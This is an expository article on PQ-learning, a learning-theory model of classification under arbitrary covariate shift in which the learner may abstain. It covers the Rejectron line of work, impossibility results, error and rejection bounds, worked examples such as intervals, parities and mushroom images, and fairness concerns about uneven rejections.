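# PQ-learning and the Rejectron algorithm

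## Learning theory when test inputs differ from training inputs

PQ-learning is a mathematical model of classification, the task of assigning one of two labels to an input such as an image or a message. A learning algorithm (the "learner") receives labelled examples whose inputs come from a distribution P, which gives each possible input a fixed probability. It must then label inputs from a second distribution, Q, of which it sees only unlabelled examples. Q may differ from P in any way, and the learner may decline to label an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and Rejectron, an algorithm that solves it for a very broad family of problems.

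P and Q can differ by accident or by design. A system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans from pre-2019 data was trained on no cases of COVID-19, and spammers keep producing new variants of explicit images to get past filters. Much of the research on such failures concerns perturbations of test inputs that are carefully crafted, as Montasser (2023) describes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, and often too small for a person to notice. PQ-learning instead allows arbitrary test inputs, including an explicit image with a large coloured rectangle over it or a scan with plain signs of a new disease.

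### Classes of classifiers and the usual guarantee

A classifier is a function that labels every input 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A learner cannot infer the labels of other inputs from a finite set of examples without some assumption about the true labelling rule. Learning theory represents this assumption as a class C of candidate classifiers. A simple example is the class of intervals, where inputs are numbers and each classifier labels a number positive exactly when it lies between two endpoints, a and b. The "normal range" for a blood test is a rule of this form.

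A problem is *realizable* if some classifier f in C labels every input correctly. It is *agnostic* if C might not contain such a classifier, either because some labels are wrong or because the true rule lies outside C. Most PQ-learning theory concerns the realizable case.

The most direct way to learn is empirical risk minimization (ERM), choosing a classifier in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Theorists often assume an "ERM oracle" that returns such a classifier for any labelled data set, and ignore how long the search takes. In the realizable case, f makes no mistakes on the training data, so ERM returns a classifier that also makes none. All the classifiers in C that make no training mistakes form the *version space*, which usually contains many classifiers besides f.

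How strongly a perfect fit to the training data indicates accuracy on new inputs depends on how rich C is. If C contained every possible function, it could fit any set of labels, so a perfect fit would be no evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Richness is measured by how many different labelings the class can produce on a finite set of inputs, because the number of classifiers is infinite even for a simple class such as intervals. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can label two points in all four ways: neither positive, only the left, only the right, or both. They have VC dimension 2 because, with three points, they cannot make the outer two positive and the middle one negative.

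Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) labelings of m points, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Once m exceeds d, this bound grows far more slowly than 2^m, the number of conceivable labelings. On 2n points, the bound is at most about (2n)^d. Intervals produce exactly 1 + m(m+1)/2 labelings of m points. For 200 points, that is 20,101 labelings out of 2^200 conceivable ones, a number with 61 digits.

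The standard guarantee for P = Q starts with a single classifier whose error rate is above ε. The probability that it labels n random training examples correctly is at most (1−ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). If C held only N classifiers, the probability that any with error above ε labeled every example correctly would be at most N·e^(−εn), which drops to δ once n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. For an infinite class, the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of n inputs. Only the labelings of those 2n points matter, so (2n)^d replaces N. With high probability, every classifier in the version space therefore has an error rate of at most about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, so doubling the data roughly halves the bound. Goldwasser and colleagues write this bound as Õ(d/n), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

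### What goes wrong when P and Q differ

The argument above relies on the inference that a classifier that often errs on test inputs would also have erred on some training inputs, so ERM would have discarded it. This inference requires P = Q. If a classifier is wrong only in a region where P has almost no probability, training is unlikely to reveal the error, yet Q may put all of its probability there.

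*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the labelling rule. PQ-learning is limited to this setting, so the same f is correct for training and test inputs. This restriction is often reasonable. For explicit images, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that US law defines an illegal image by the image itself, so the correct label changes only if the law changes.

The usual measure of how far P and Q differ is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all events E, between the probability of E under P and under Q. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5, the distance is 0.5. An equivalent description, useful in proofs, is that one can produce a draw from Q by drawing from P and then changing the result with probability equal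 to the distance.

Since "the classifier h is wrong" is an event, the error rate of h under Q is at most its error rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. More training data reduces the first term but not the second. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) gives a similar bound for the agnostic case, with a sampling term that falls as the training set grows and a fixed penalty of twice the total variation distance. When P and Q do not overlap, these bounds give no guarantee because the total variation distance is 1.

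*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in general, no learner can guarantee better than chance accuracy on Q, even by studying unlabelled inputs from Q. ("Domain adaptation" means learning on one distribution in order to predict on another.) In the paper's construction, test inputs come from a short stretch of the line where training inputs rarely fall, and the two distributions never produce the same point. Two labelling rules agree on every training point and disagree on every test point, so the learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, however many labelled and unlabelled examples it collects. Whatever classifier it returns, the error rates on Q under the two rules add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. It follows that for every learner there is a labelling rule under which its error rate on Q is at least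 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This happens even though C contains, for either rule, a classifier that is almost perfect on both distributions.

The same reasoning applies to the exactly realizable case. Suppose P yields only numbers between 0 and 1, all labeled positive, and Q yields only numbers above 1 and up to 2. The intervals [0, 1] and [0, 2] both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on every test input.

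### Assumptions that earlier theory made

The common remedy was to assume that every input possible under Q is also possible under P, and that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds some constant w. The error rate on Q is then at most w times the error rate on P, because each misclassified input is at most w times as likely under Q as under P. With w = 10, a classifier that errs on 0.1% of inputs from P errs on at most 1% of inputs from Q. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, concluded from this that a class that is efficiently learnable without a shift remains learnable with one, though the number of examples needed grows polynomially with w.

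The assumption is strong. It fails when the test data contain something new, such as the first scans of an unknown disease, and a spammer has no reason to send emails that satisfy it.

A bounded ratio is not always enough either. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. The exact theorem appears in Ben-David's (2012) lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. In the theorem, Q(x) is at most 2P(x), C has VC dimension 1, and some classifier in C labels every *test* input correctly. Even so, when ε + δ < 1/2, no learner can guarantee error at most ε with probability 1−δ unless it has at least √((1−2(ε+δ))·|X|) labelled and unlabelled examples in total, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.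 For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000 examples.

In the hard case, the possible inputs are split at random into two halves, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1. Training inputs come from both halves, but test inputs come from only one. C consists of the two constant classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", one of which labels every test input correctly. The learner can only find out which one by seeing a test input that also occurred in training, and this is rare until the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of |X|.

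This example is difficult because neither constant classifier fits the training labels. Ben-David notes that if C also contains a perfect classifier for the training inputs, a bounded ratio is enough and the learner needs no test inputs. Pagnoni and colleagues go further and argue that the hard case is little help in understanding covariate shift, since the underlying labels are just as hard to learn when P = Q.

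The theorem holds even with a bounded ratio, although Goldwasser and colleagues cite it as showing that covariate shift is intractable in the worst case without assumptions like a bounded ratio. It also relies on a class that fits only the test labels, whereas in realizable PQ-learning a single f in C is correct everywhere and P and Q need not overlap at all. The 2010 impossibility result matches that setting more closely.

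Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call worst-case results of this type pessimistic because they emphasise problems that are hard but rare. Their alternative is to average a learner's error over a known distribution of possible problems. PQ-learning keeps the worst-case standard but allows the learner to decline to answer on some inputs.

### Abstaining, and seeing the test inputs first

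A *selective classifier* may reject an input, that is, give it no label. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) brought a strict form of it into learning theory. Their learner produces a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The program must be reliable, meaning that it never gives a wrong label. With high probability it must also be useful, meaning that it says "I don't know" on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.

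The method keeps the whole version space instead of picking one classifier from it. When every candidate in it gives an input the same label, that label must be right, because the true rule is among the candidates. When they disagree, the program outputs "I don't know". One example is learning the definition of a dependant in US tax law. The candidates may disagree about a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, and the program can then abstain instead of misclassifying her.

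Kivinen (1990) proved a negative result for learners that are allowed no errors, in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*. As Goldwasser and colleagues summarise it, such learners need exponentially many examples even for rectangles, and even when training and test inputs come from the same uniform distribution. Later work on selective classification mostly kept the assumption that P = Q, apart from research on inputs that arrive one at a time.

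PQ-learning also draws on *transductive learning*, which Vapnik developed. The learner receives the unlabelled test inputs together with the training data and has to label that particular set, as happens when a system processes its inputs in batches. In semi-supervised learning, which is closely related, the learner also sees unlabelled inputs but has to do well on future ones. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) observes that unlabelled inputs help little in the worst case when P = Q. The training inputs already show the learner which inputs are common.

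When Q is arbitrary, the unlabelled test inputs are the learner's only evidence of which inputs are likely under Q. The learner cannot determine the right labels from this evidence, as the 2010 impossibility result shows, but can use it to decide where not to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore combined unlabelled test inputs with the option to abstain, and asked for few errors on inputs from Q and few rejections of inputs from P.

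## What PQ-learning requires: few errors on Q, few rejections on P

### The definition

A PQ-learner receives n random inputs from P with their correct labels, and n random inputs from Q without labels. It is also given the class C, which contains the true labelling rule f, but it is not given f, P or Q. It outputs a selective classifier, which consists of a classifier h and an acceptance set S. For an input x, the selective classifier outputs h(x) if x is in S and rejects x otherwise.

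Goldwasser and colleagues judge this output by two probabilities, both of which concern fresh inputs and not the samples that the learner has already used:

- rej_P, the rejection rate on P, is the probability that an input from P lies outside S.
- err_Q, the error rate on Q, is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h gives it the wrong label.

For chosen values of ε and δ, the learner succeeds with n examples if, for every P, every Q and every f in C,

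rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The allowance δ covers unlucky samples. To "PQ-learn C", a learner must achieve this for every positive ε and δ, run in polynomial time, and need a number of examples n that is at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The same n must work for all pairs of distributions, so the learner cannot use more examples when P and Q are far apart. An adversary may choose Q knowing f, P and the algorithm, but must do so before the samples are drawn.

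Later papers state the condition slightly differently. Kalai and Kanade require each rate to be at most ε, which is the same requirement up to a factor of two. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) sets the permitted rejection rate separately from the permitted error rate, which is useful when one failure is more serious than the other. For example, a hospital might accept a system that sends 5% of ordinary scans to a radiologist, but not one that mislabels 5% of new scans.

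Either half of the requirement is easy to meet on its own. Rejecting everything avoids all errors but gives a rejection rate of 1 on P, while answering 0 everywhere avoids all rejections but may be wrong on all of Q. Rivest and Sloan's error-free method answers only when every classifier in the version space gives the same answer. It also fails, because it can reject every test input even when P = Q, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). PQ-learning therefore has to tolerate a few errors to give answers.

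### Why the rejection rate refers to P

PQ-learning limits rejections on P, even though the classifier will be used on Q, because no learner can guarantee few rejections on Q. In the earlier example, the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 2] fit the training data equally well but disagree on every test input, so each input the learner accepts is an error under exactly one of the two rules. The two error rates therefore add up to the share of Q that the learner accepts. To keep both at or below ε, it must reject at least 1 − 2ε of Q.

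It is fairer to judge the learner by its rejections of inputs from P, because it has labelled examples from P. Rejecting such an input is a kind of false alarm, and Kalai and Kanade call the rate of these rejections, rej_P, the "false rejection rate".

Users can also measure this rate without labels by drawing fresh inputs from P and counting how many fall outside S. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is within about one percentage point of the truth at 95% confidence. They can measure the rejection rate on Q the same way, but not err_Q, which depends on the unknown test labels. For err_Q, users have to rely on the theorem and its assumptions.

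A low rejection rate on P does limit the rejection rate on Q, written rej_Q, to the extent that the distributions overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues give two bounds. The first uses the total variation distance, TV:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we can generate an input from Q by drawing x from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). The final input lies outside S only if x was already outside S or we changed it. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives the bound.

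The second bound covers test inputs that are at most k times as likely under Q as under P. For x drawn from Q,

Pr[x is outside S and Q(x) ≤ k·P(x)] ≤ k·rej_P.

The left side is the sum of Q(x) over the rejected inputs that satisfy the condition. Each term is at most k·P(x), and the sum of P(x) over all rejected inputs is rej_P. In particular, if rej_P is 0, the selective classifier answers every test input that could also have come from P.

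The second bound can be far stronger. Suppose P is uniform from −1 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 1, so their densities satisfy Q(x) = 2P(x) for every test input x. With rej_P = 0.01, the first bound allows a rejection rate of 51% on Q, but the second allows only 2%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this pair to point out that a learner that rejects little of P must accept almost all of Q here, so the test inputs it accepts cannot resemble P as a whole.

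Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the gap with mushrooms. A system learns to label mushrooms as edible or not from images of 100 species, all equally common in training. The test images show nine of these species and one new one, all equally common. The distributions overlap only on the nine familiar species, each with probability 0.01 under P and 0.1 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91. If the system rejects nothing from P, the first bound allows it to reject 91% of the test images, but it can reject only those of the new species, which make up 10%. The distance is large mainly because the test set omits 91 familiar species, and their absence is no reason to reject any test image.

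A quantity from Kalai and Kanade's later paper combines the two bounds. They define D_k as the total excess of Q(x) over k·P(x), which is the sum of Q(x) − k·P(x) over the inputs where this difference is positive. At k = 1 it equals the total variation distance. Each rejected input contributes at most k·P(x) plus its own excess to the rejection rate on Q, so

rej_Q ≤ k·rej_P + D_k for every k ≥ 1.

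In the mushroom example, D_10 is 0.1, the probability of the new species. If the system also wrongly rejects one familiar species that appears in the test set, rej_P is 0.01 and the bound at k = 10 is 0.2, which equals the share of test images the system rejects.

### The ideal acceptance set

If the learner knew P and Q, it could solve the problem directly by accepting the set

S* = {x : Q(x) ≤ P(x)/ε}.

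It would then reject an input only when that input is more than 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P. Every rejected input has P(x) < ε·Q(x), and summing over these inputs shows that the rejection rate on P is at most ε. Every accepted input is at most 1/ε times as likely under Q as under P, so the error rate on Q is at most err_P(h)/ε, where err_P(h) is the error rate of h on P. Given enough data, standard learning can produce an h with err_P(h) at most ε², which makes the error rate on Q at most ε and the sum of the two rates at most 2ε. If ε = 0.1 and h errs on 1% of inputs from P, the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are each at most 10%.

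The set S* also gives the tightest possible limit on rejections from Q. If an acceptance set rejects no more of P than S* does, it rejects no more of Q either. This is because S* rejects exactly the inputs for which ε·Q(x) − P(x) is positive, so no other choice of rejected inputs gives a larger total for this difference. In the mushroom example, S* with ε = 0.1 rejects only the new species, which gives the 10% figure.

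A learner cannot in general estimate S* from samples. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, P and Q are both uniform over all possible inputs, so S* contains everything. In the second, P is uniform over a random half of the inputs and Q over the other half, so S* excludes every test input. The learner could tell the two apart by finding an input that occurs in both samples, which is possible only when P = Q. As in Ben-David and Urner's hard case, such matches are rare until the sample sizes reach roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs (the "birthday paradox"). With a trillion possible inputs and 1,000 examples from each distribution, the chance of a match in the first situation is about one in a million.

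PQ-learning remains possible because the learner only has to reject inputs on which h might be wrong, rather than find S*, and the class C limits where h can be wrong. Suppose the inputs in the example above are a trillion evenly spaced numbers and C is the class of intervals. An interval that fits the training data can differ from f only in short stretches near f's endpoints. A random split puts about as many test inputs as training inputs in those stretches, so h is accurate on Q too. The learner can safely accept every input, even though P and Q have no input in common and S* would reject all of Q.

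A learner can also apply the rule behind S* to whole regions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, divide the inputs into regions and reject a region when its probability under P is at most ε times its probability under Q. Summing over the rejected regions again gives a rejection rate of at most ε on P. Where a region's probability under Q is at most ε times its probability under P, any label will do, because these regions together have probability at most ε under Q. In the remaining regions, they obtain an accurate classifier from a learner that may reject a whole test distribution but has accepted this part of it. The total error rate on Q is at most 2ε. The probability of a region is much easier to estimate than that of a single input, although most of their proof is devoted to finding suitable regions.

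### Several test distributions at once

The definition does not limit errors on P. If Q is very different from P, a selective classifier could satisfy the definition and still mislabel many inputs from P. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by mixing samples, and the same method handles several test distributions.

Suppose there are r test distributions, Q_1 to Q_r, with n unlabelled inputs from each, and n extra unlabelled inputs from P. To build a combined test sample, choose one of the r + 1 sources at random, take an unused input from it, and repeat this n times. The result is a sample from the average of the r + 1 distributions, here called Q. Now run a PQ-learner on it with the stricter target ε/(r + 1). With probability at least 1 − δ,

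(r + 1)·(rej_P + err_Q) ≤ ε.

Since Q is an average, (r + 1)·err_Q is the sum of the error rates on P and on all the test distributions. Therefore

rej_P + err_P + err_Q1 + … + err_Qr ≤ ε.

One selective classifier is now reliable on all r test distributions. It also answers correctly on at least 1 − ε of inputs from P, as an ordinary learned classifier would. With three test distributions and ε = 0.04, the learner has to meet a target of 0.01 on the mixture. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target shrinks, so r can be polynomially large. The learner needs samples from every distribution in advance, and the guarantee does not cover distributions left out of the mixture.

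### Hard cases

When Q and P do not overlap, a PQ-learner may reject every test input. This is sometimes unavoidable, as the interval example shows, but the definition allows it even when it is unnecessary. Suppose C contains only the two constant classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1". One labelled example reveals which is correct, so the learner could answer everywhere without error. A learner that rejected everything outside the range of P would also satisfy the definition. A later section discusses a fixed penalty for each abstention on Q, which would distinguish these two learners.

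A related weakness is that err_Q is the joint probability that an input is accepted and misclassified, so it can be small because the selective classifier accepts few inputs. If the classifier accepts 4% of inputs from Q and misclassifies all of them, err_Q is 0.04. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call this joint probability "generalized risk" and distinguish it from "selective risk", the share of errors among accepted inputs. Generalized risk describes the risk of an undetected failure for any input that enters the system. They recommend it for comparing methods overall, but consider selective risk useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues use the joint probability in their theorems, but plot the share of errors among accepted inputs in their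 experiments.

A user can bound the fraction of answers that are wrong by dividing the bound on err_Q by the acceptance rate on Q, which can be measured without labels. If err_Q is at most 0.02 and the selective classifier accepts half of the test inputs, at most 4% of its answers are wrong. If it accepts only 2% of them, every answer could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. Anyone who relies on individual answers should therefore check the acceptance rate first.

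Rejections can also fall mainly on particular groups of people. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of P and 10% of Q. Rejecting all its members adds only 0.001 to rej_P, so a learner with ε = 0.01 may do so, leaving a tenth of the test population without an answer. More generally, if a group makes up a share s of P, the rejection rate among its members in P is at most rej_P/s, so the guarantee is stronger for groups that are better represented in the training data. With rej_P = 0.01, the rate is at most 5% for a group that makes up a fifth of P, but the bound gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1%.

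Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ-learning as a substitute for such data. Their example is commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces. These systems were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data consisted largely of light-skinned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting a more diverse sample even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all. Abstaining may spare an under-represented group from harmful misclassifications, but it can also withhold correct answers or single out people who would prefer to remain anonymous.

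Research on other selective classifiers suggests this concern is realistic. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while average accuracy improves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that pass uncertain cases to a person, since those cases are often concentrated in under-represented groups.

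Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured how unevenly three image classifiers abstained on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. The classifiers answered only when the difference between their two highest class scores was large enough, with a threshold chosen to accept about 80% of images. The acceptance rate for the worst-served combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using the highest score alone reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error among accepted images by about 2 points. On a second data set, the same change increased errors in the worst-served setting by 5 to 7 points. A single rule that ignores group membership can therefore reject very unevenly, and a remedy for one data set may not suit another. Because these systems used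 confidence thresholds, the figures do not show how uneven a PQ-learner's rejections would be.

PQ-learning assumes that the labelling rule stays fixed, and abstaining does not help if it changes. Suppose Q = P, but every correct label is reversed at test time. The unlabelled test inputs give no sign of the change. A PQ-learner still has to accept nearly all of them, because they come from P, and an h that was accurate under the old rule is now wrong on nearly all of them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the general point that when the rule may change arbitrarily, labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs do not determine a classifier's accuracy on the test distribution.

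Chandrasekaran and colleagues extend the definition to allow some change. They measure the change by the errors of the classifier in C with the smallest sum of training and test error, and let the permitted error rate on Q grow with those errors. If the old rule still has the smallest sum and is wrong on 2% of test inputs, the bound rises from ε to ε + 0.02. When every label is reversed and Q = P, the two errors of any classifier add up to 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

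## Why the learner must be able to abstain and must see the test inputs

Unlike ordinary classification, PQ-learning lets the learner abstain and gives it a sample of unlabelled test inputs. Kalai and Kanade state that both are provably necessary, meaning that if either is missing, some simple classes cannot be PQ-learned, however much labelled data the learner has. The class of two constant classifiers, however, requires neither.

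### The need to abstain

If the training distribution P always returns the same input, every labelled example is a copy of that input, and the learner finds out only its label. Goldwasser and colleagues use this case to show that a learner cannot guarantee few errors on arbitrary test inputs unless it is allowed to reject some of them.

A proof by Kalai and Kanade uses an example with only two inputs, 1 and 2, where C includes all four ways of labelling them. P always returns 1, and Q returns 1 and 2 equally often. The training data are the same whether the correct label of 2 is 0 or 1. If a coin flip decides that label, a learner that cannot abstain mislabels 2 half the time, so its expected error rate on Q is at least 1/4. If Q always returned 2, the expected error rate would be 1/2.

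The argument works only if C contains two classifiers that agree on every input possible under P but disagree on some other input, Q produces that other input often, and the learner must answer. It holds for any sample sizes. Even a learner that knew P and Q exactly would still lack the label of that input, so unlabelled test inputs are no substitute for abstaining. A learner that may abstain can reject input 2, which gives an error rate of 0 on Q and a rejection rate of 0 on P.

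The same thing happens with more natural classes, and when P and Q overlap. A halfspace classifier in the plane labels the points on one side of a straight line 1 and those on the other side 0. Kalai and Kanade consider lines through the origin, with P uniform over two opposite points, u and −u. Q is uniform over these two points and another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine which side of the line v is on. A learner that guesses wrong about v is also wrong about −v, so its error rate on Q is 1/2. Rejecting v and −v again does not require rejecting any points from P.

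*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the same argument about imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. If the expert encounters entirely different situations in the test environment, even infinitely many training demonstrations do not determine the right actions there. The learner is therefore allowed to stop partway through a task.

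### The need to see test inputs

Now suppose the learner may abstain, but must choose both h and S from the labelled data alone. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that a single accepted mistake is enough to defeat it, because Q can put all its probability on that input, which makes the error rate on Q equal to 1. A spammer could do this by resending one image that gets past a filter. It can also happen without an adversary, for example when a new disease produces many similar scans. Each scan may look normal by itself, so a method that judges every input separately cannot notice the suspicious cluster. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, failed on repeated mistakes in an experiment described in a later section.

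This argument has a gap as a proof about PQ-learning. The definition fixes Q before the samples are drawn, so Q cannot be chosen to target a mistake in a classifier that does not yet exist. Choosing Q at random closes the gap, as the following example shows.

Let the inputs be the numbers 1 to N, with P uniform over them. C contains the all-zero function and every function that is 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. Its VC dimension is 1, because functions in C can give any single input either label, but no function in C labels two inputs 1. Draw x uniformly at random from 1 to N and let Q always return x. Then flip a fair coin to decide whether the true label of x is 0 or 1. All other inputs have the label 0.

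The n labelled examples cover at most n of the N inputs, so x is missing from them with probability at least 1 − n/N. When x is missing, every training label is 0 whichever way the coin landed. The learner's choice of h and S then cannot depend on the coin flip, nor on which of the unseen inputs is x. If the learner rejects at most ε of P, S leaves out at most εN inputs. The probability that x is both unseen and accepted is therefore at least 1 − ε − n/N, and in that case h(x) is wrong half the time. Hence

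expected error rate on Q ≥ ½(1 − ε − n/N).

With N = 1,000, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.4. Since it is an average over the random choices, at least one choice of x and label gives an expected error rate this high.

More training data does not help in general. In PQ-learning, n may depend on ε and δ but not on P, so we can make N as large as we like for a given n. (To keep the class fixed, let C label all positive integers and let P use only the first N.) As N grows, the bound approaches ½(1 − ε). Allowing the learner to exceed its rejection limit with probability δ lowers the bound by at most δ/2. For small ε and δ, the bound is still far above the permitted error, so no learner of this kind can PQ-learn the class.

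h can be accurate under P and still fail on Q. A classifier that answers 0 everywhere is wrong on at most one input in 1,000 under P, but its error rate on Q can be 1.

A learner that sees the test inputs finds n copies of x. If x was also in the training data, it knows the label. Otherwise it rejects x and answers 0 everywhere else. Its error rate on Q is 0, and its rejection rate on P is 1/N, or 0.1% in the example. The test inputs contain no information about the label of x, but the learner can use them to identify which input to reject. Without them, the only safe policy is to reject every unseen input, which means rejecting at least 90% of P.

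The learner needs information about Q, and an exact description of Q would serve as well as a sample. It must have this information before it chooses S. An adversary can exploit a learner that has already committed to S by repeating a mistake, but if the learner chooses S after seeing the test inputs, the repetition lets it detect the mistake.

### How both help with intervals

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on the line to illustrate combining abstention with access to the test inputs. In this example, the learner's best policy depends on whether the training data contain any positive examples.

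Suppose the positive inputs form an interval, and the training inputs 4, 5 and 6 are positive while 1, 2, 8 and 9 are negative. The interval's left endpoint must lie between 2 and 4, and its right endpoint between 6 and 8. The learner can label everything from 4 to 6 positive, label everything up to 2 or from 8 onwards negative, and reject only the inputs between 2 and 4 or between 6 and 8. It then makes no errors, whatever the test distribution Q is.

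This policy also rejects few inputs from P, without using the test inputs. A fresh input falls in one of the gaps only if it would become the outermost positive or the nearest negative on its side. Among n + 1 random inputs, at most four are in these positions, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the fresh one. The average rejection rate is therefore at most 4/(n + 1), or about 0.4% for 1,000 examples.

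Abstaining and seeing the test inputs become important when every training example is negative. In ordinary learning this case is trivial, since answering "negative" everywhere is accurate on the training distribution P. With a different test distribution Q, it becomes a form of anomaly detection, as when a platform wants to recognise illegal images but has none to train on. If the positive inputs form an interval, that interval might be empty or might lie between any two neighbouring training inputs. In the second case, answering "negative" everywhere could be wrong on every test input.

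The learner can solve this by rejecting any region that contains more than k test inputs and no training inputs, and answering "negative" elsewhere. The true interval contains no training input, so it lies within one gap between neighbouring training inputs (or beyond the outermost ones). If the learner rejects that gap, it makes no errors. Otherwise, the gap holds at most k test inputs, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test sample.

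A larger k allows more errors but leads to fewer rejections. With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the test sample. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each. If these gaps are of average size, rejecting them means rejecting about 1% of P. Even if they are the widest gaps, the rejected share of P averages less than 6%, provided P is spread continuously over the line.

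When P = Q, the same rule almost certainly rejects no test inputs. A gap can hold more than 100 test inputs only if 101 consecutive inputs in the combined sample all come from the test set, and the probability of this is below 2^−101 for any given run of 101 inputs.

### Rejecting every input whose label is open

An alternative that needs no test inputs is Rivest and Sloan's error-free method, which rejects an input whenever two classifiers in the version space disagree about it. It makes no errors on any Q because, as *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) points out, a label guaranteed to be correct remains correct when the input comes from a different distribution.

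An error-free learner must abstain whenever two candidate rules fit the training data but disagree about an input, because either could be the true rule. No error-free learner can therefore answer more often than one that abstains only on those inputs. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits this optimality result to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who called the task "perfect selective classification".

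The method rejects too many inputs. Suppose the classifiers are intervals and the training labels are all negative. For any new input, some short interval around it fits the data, and so does the empty interval. The two disagree about that input, so the learner rejects every input it has not seen. If P is spread continuously over the line, the learner rejects everything, even when P = Q. In the single-point example with Q = P, the method rejects at least 90% of inputs, although answering 0 everywhere would be wrong on at most 0.1% of them. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) refers to a theorem of El-Yaniv and Wiener in which the method also accepts no inputs.

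The star number of C determines how often an error-free learner must abstain in the worst case, according to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). It is the largest s for which there are s inputs and a classifier h in C such that, for each of these inputs, another classifier in C disagrees with h on that input and agrees with h on the other s − 1. For the single-point class on N inputs, the star number is N, because changing the all-zero function at any one input gives another classifier in the class. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, so an error-free learner may have to abstain on nearly every input even when the VC dimension is small.

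The method rejects few inputs from P when the star number s is small. It rejects a fresh input only if some classifier disagrees with f on that input and agrees with f on all n training inputs. Among any n + 1 inputs, at most s can have a classifier that disagrees with f on that input and agrees with f on the other n, so the average rejection rate on P is at most s/(n + 1).

A learner for parity functions needs to abstain but does not need the test inputs, so the second necessity claim concerns classes in general rather than each class separately. A parity function takes a string of d bits and outputs 1 if a particular selection of them contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If 110 has the label 1 and 011 has the label 0, then 101 must have the label 1, because it is the bit-by-bit sum of the other two (with 1 + 1 = 0) and the labels add in the same way. Kalai and Kanade show that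 a learner can PQ-learn parities by answering only on inputs that are sums of training inputs. The star number is d, so with 20 bits and 1,999 examples the average rejection rate on P is at most 1%.

For the many classes with a large or infinite star number, a PQ-learner must classify some inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. It uses the test inputs to ensure that these inputs have low total probability under Q.

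### When test inputs are not available in advance

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that some applications can provide a test sample first because they classify their inputs all at once or in batches. Many other systems must respond to each input as it arrives, but some of them can still benefit from selective classification afterwards. For example, a detector of offensive images might have to answer immediately, but its operator could run the selective classifier once a day, flag the rejected images for inspection and block them later. It would also be valuable to recognise, even after the fact, that a group of unusual lung scans came from a new disease.

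Labelling some of the test inputs may be forbidden or expensive. On a messaging platform, the training data may consist only of public messages while the test data include private ones, which privacy rules may forbid people to read and label. Unlabelled inputs can also be much cheaper than labelled ones. Goel and colleagues give the example of public dashcam footage, which shows what expert drivers encounter in a new city but not their steering commands.

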